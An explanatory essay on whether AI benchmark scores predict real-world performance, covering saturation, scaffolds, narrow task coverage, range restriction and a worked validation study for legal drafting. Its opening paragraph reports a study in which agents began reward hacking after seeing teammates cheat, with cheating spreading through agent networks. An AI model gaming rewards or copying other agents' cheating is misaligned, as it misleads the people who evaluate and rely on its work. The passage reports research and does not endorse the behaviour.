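Tests of single agents may also predict poorly how agents behave in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated once they had seen a teammate do it, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that runs many agents together would need to test them as a group.

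### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when most models score close to the maximum. Its scores then can't distinguish good models from very good ones, just as grades can't distinguish applicants who all have a 4.0 average.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) uses a result from test theory to show that tasks nearly all agents pass or fail give little information about their ability. If a share *p* of agents pass a task, the information it gives is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). That product is .25 when half of them pass and about .05, or a fifth as much, when 95% or only 5% pass. When Ndzomga kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had passed, the number of tasks fell by 44% to 70% and the agents' ranking stayed nearly the same.

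Luck matters more when scores are close. Suppose one model solves 98% of a certain kind of task in the long run and another solves 97%. On a benchmark with 100 such tasks, the weaker model would match or beat the stronger one about four times in ten.

### The software around the model

An AI agent is a model plus the software that runs it, often called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model tools, stores its notes and controls when it retries, so an agent's benchmark score reflects the model and scaffold together.

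Suppose a model scores 100% on a reasoning test with software its developer adapted for it, and 70% with the test's standard software. A competitor that scores 80% with the standard software would rank above or below the model depending on which of the two scores a buyer used. The higher score is the better guide for a company that will adapt its software to the model. The lower score is closer to what the company would get from a general-purpose setup, but its own software could produce a third result.

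Rankings seem to be easier to predict than scores when an agent's scaffold, the software around the model, changes. Ndzomga tried to predict agents' scores on eight benchmarks from a selection of each benchmark's tasks. With the best selection method, *R*² was .90 when the formula was fitted to data that included other agents with the same scaffold, and .65 when the scaffold was new. The rank correlation stayed at .90 or above. This is encouraging for someone who only needs to know which agent is better, but some of the agreement was inevitable because the selected tasks were part of the benchmark. Predicting performance on work outside the benchmark would be harder.

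### Narrow coverage of paid work

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, with the US labour market. They had a language model match a sample of the tasks to occupations in a government database, and human checkers agreed with about 90% of the matches. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of US workers. Other fields also involve mostly digital work but get very few tasks:

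| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues think developers choose tasks that are easy to describe and to check automatically. Those tasks rarely involve dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

A benchmark's predictions can still be right when its coverage is poor. Because benchmark scores share a strong general factor, a model that does well on coding tests will probably do better than most models at legal work too. But a buyer can't tell how much better, or how often the model will get a contract right, because almost nobody has tested it on contracts. Success rates can differ greatly even across technical tasks at one company, as they did for OpenAI's agents.

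### Small differences among the best models

Range restriction matters most to a buyer who considers only the best models. Suppose a benchmark correlates at .88 with some outcome across a whole leaderboard, about the correlation Zhu found between an average of several benchmarks and an economic benchmark. If a company considers only the top tenth of models and scores follow a bell curve, the spread of scores on its shortlist is about 40% of the spread on the whole leaderboard.

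John Hunter used a formula to estimate the correlation among applicants from the correlation among employees, and it also works in the opposite direction. If *r* is the correlation across all models and *u* is the shortlist's spread as a fraction of the leaderboard's, the correlation on the shortlist is

*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²) = (.88 × .40) / √(1 − .774 + .774 × .16) = .60.

The same formula gives these results for other shortlists. The last column is the chance that, if the buyer picks two models from the group at random, the one with the higher score also does better on the outcome:

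| Spread of scores, compared with all models | Correlation with the outcome | Chance that the higher scorer does better |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | .88 | 84% |
| 70% | .79 | 79% |
| 40% | .60 | 70% |
| 20% | .35 | 61% |

Models with similar scores are harder to rank correctly than a random pair. If the scores of two models on the 40% shortlist differ by half of the shortlist's standard deviation, the higher scorer does better only about 60% of the time.

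A correlation of .60 is higher than the validity of any hiring method in Sackett and colleagues' review, so the scores are worth looking at. A buyer can rely on them to rule out weak models, but a small lead at the top shouldn't outweigh a large difference in price or speed. If the choice matters a lot, the buyer can test the few remaining models on some of its own work.

### How often do researchers check?

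Researchers seldom check whether a benchmark predicts anything outside itself. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and ended with 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark. A team of 29 experts then recorded what each paper did:

| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures what it should | 53.4% |
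| Compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The first figure is generous because it includes papers that only argued that their design reflects what users want. Papers can compare a benchmark with a realistic setting without correlating its scores with any outcome, so the share that measured predictive validity is probably well below 31.2%.

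These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately (.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, including many that buyers now rely on.

### Starting from the claim

Whether a benchmark is valid depends on the conclusion drawn from its scores. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that can solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It takes little extra evidence to conclude that the model can also solve textbook linear algebra questions, but far more to conclude that it reasons as well as a human expert.

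Anka Reuel, one of the leaders of that work, makes a similar point about GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice science questions, in the talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* Reuel notes that developers present a high GPQA score as evidence of "graduate level reasoning". One user might take that score to mean that the model can write a research paper, and another that it can help with high school homework. Each of these conclusions needs its own evidence.

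Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend a procedure from educational testing. Researchers state the conclusion they want to draw, list the conditions under which it would be sound, gather evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Evidence for a forecast of job performance has to include data on job performance.

### A validation study, step by step

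Suppose a company with 30 law offices wants to know whether a legal benchmark can help it choose a model to draft tenancy agreements.

The company should begin by naming the decision. It has to choose one model from those on sale, so it needs the benchmark to rank strong models correctly, but not to predict exactly how often each will succeed. A regulator would need different evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act mentions benchmarks as indicators of whether a model poses a systemic risk. A study of tenancy agreements wouldn't help a regulator assess that risk.

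Next, the company needs an outcome, such as the minutes a lawyer spends correcting each draft. It should measure the reliability of this outcome by having two lawyers correct the same drafts without knowing which model wrote them. Using a language model as the judge would be cheaper but may be less reliable. Patel and colleagues report that on one industrial benchmark, agreement with an AI judge was .61, compared with .74 to .82 among human experts.

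Correction times vary for many reasons, such as how complicated the tenancy is. Suppose only 10% of the variance between drafts comes from the model that wrote them, so a single draft has a reliability of .10. The average of 50 drafts per model then has a reliability of

(50 × .10) / (1 + 49 × .10) = .85.

Averaging reduces random error but doesn't remove a shared bias, such as a preference among all the lawyers for one model's style.

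Speed may also be the wrong outcome. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that evaluations should measure how a system changes what people can do, including what they can do later without it. A junior lawyer who corrects AI drafts all year, for example, might never learn to write an agreement. Mondal and Bhardwaj describe 28 cases in which systems did well on tests but weren't useful in practice. In one, a system that hospitals used to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed 67% of cases despite strong results in its developer's own checks. These cases show that good scores can mislead, but not how often, because the collection includes only failures.

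The company then has to choose which models to test, and it needs more of them than it would consider buying. If 15 models gave a correlation of .60 between benchmark score and correction time (with the sign reversed, so that a positive value means faster correction), the 95% interval would run from about .13 to .85. With 40 models, it would run from about .35 to .77. Several versions of one model give less evidence than the same number of unrelated models. Each model should run in the software that the offices will use. Testing 40 models on 50 drafts each would take about 670 hours if a lawyer needed 20 minutes to correct each draft. A single buyer is unlikely to pay for that, so an industry group or a government institute would be better placed to run the study.

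Before collecting any data, researchers should write down which benchmark, outcome and method of analysis they will use and what result would count as success. If they tested 20 worthless benchmarks at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one would seem to predict the outcome is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Zhu set thresholds in advance for this reason. Patel and colleagues also set theirs before running their tests, and promise to publish their position as refuted if the results don't meet them.

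The benchmark also has to improve on predictions the company can make without it. The company already knows each model's release date and its scores on public benchmarks, and a simple average of those scores may predict correction time well. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), researchers hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest. For 35 of 49 benchmarks, the typical error was below 15%. If other benchmarks could predict scores on a new legal benchmark this well, the new one might add little.

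In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Ine Gevers and Walter Daelemans tested 23 models from six families on four well-known benchmarks of common sense. They then checked whether adding these scores to each model's size and general test scores improved predictions of its performance on eight other tasks, such as working out what someone wrongly believes. They fitted the prediction formula to five families and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each family. The common-sense scores consistently improved predictions for only two of the eight tasks. Gains on other tasks were smaller or depended on the measure.

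The study also tested newer versions of the four benchmarks, in which researchers had removed flawed questions or reworded the originals. These versions did not predict the eight tasks any better, so cleaning up a benchmark does not necessarily make it more predictive. However, all eight tasks were short tests, one with only 31 questions, and unreliable scores on them may have hidden some of the benchmarks' predictive value. The models in the study are also now old.

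The strictest check is to predict the performance of models released after the study. Researchers fit the formula to today's models, publish its forecasts for new models as soon as their benchmark scores are available, and then measure the new models' drafts. Ndzomga did something similar with past data, predicting each newly submitted agent's results only from earlier agents. With the best selection method, the rank correlation was .90 and *R*² was .71, so the predictions were again more accurate for the ranking than for the scores.

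Finally, the researchers should repeat the study as models change. Publishing a successful study gives developers a reason to train towards the benchmark, which can lower its validity. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data. A legal benchmark could do the same and replace some questions each year, but the researchers would still have to check that the new questions predict as well as the old ones.

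### What carries over from research on hiring

Most of these steps come from personnel psychology. Researchers who study hiring define the job before they choose a test, measure how much supervisors agree, and ask what a test adds to an interview.

In some ways, models are easier to study than job applicants. An employer never finds out how well the people it rejected would have worked, but the law company can give the same 50 agreements to every model, including those it doesn't buy, and compare the results. It can also rerun a model on the same task without the practice effects that change a person's second score, provided the model keeps no memory of the first attempt.

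Other parts of the method don't work for benchmarks. Psychologists could pool hundreds of small studies because each one tested different workers. A hundred studies of the same 15 models would measure those 15 precisely, but they would provide little more evidence about the next generation than a single good study. Corrections for range restriction need a defined group of applicants. A leaderboard has no equivalent, because the spread of its scores depends on how many old and weak models its operator still lists.

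Validity results for benchmarks also go out of date faster than those for ability tests. Hunter's validity estimate of .51 rested mostly on data from the 1950s and 1960s, and employers could still use it decades later because people and jobs change slowly. Developers replace AI models within months. A published validity study of a benchmark should therefore give the release dates of the models and the software they ran in, so that buyers can see whether the result still applies.
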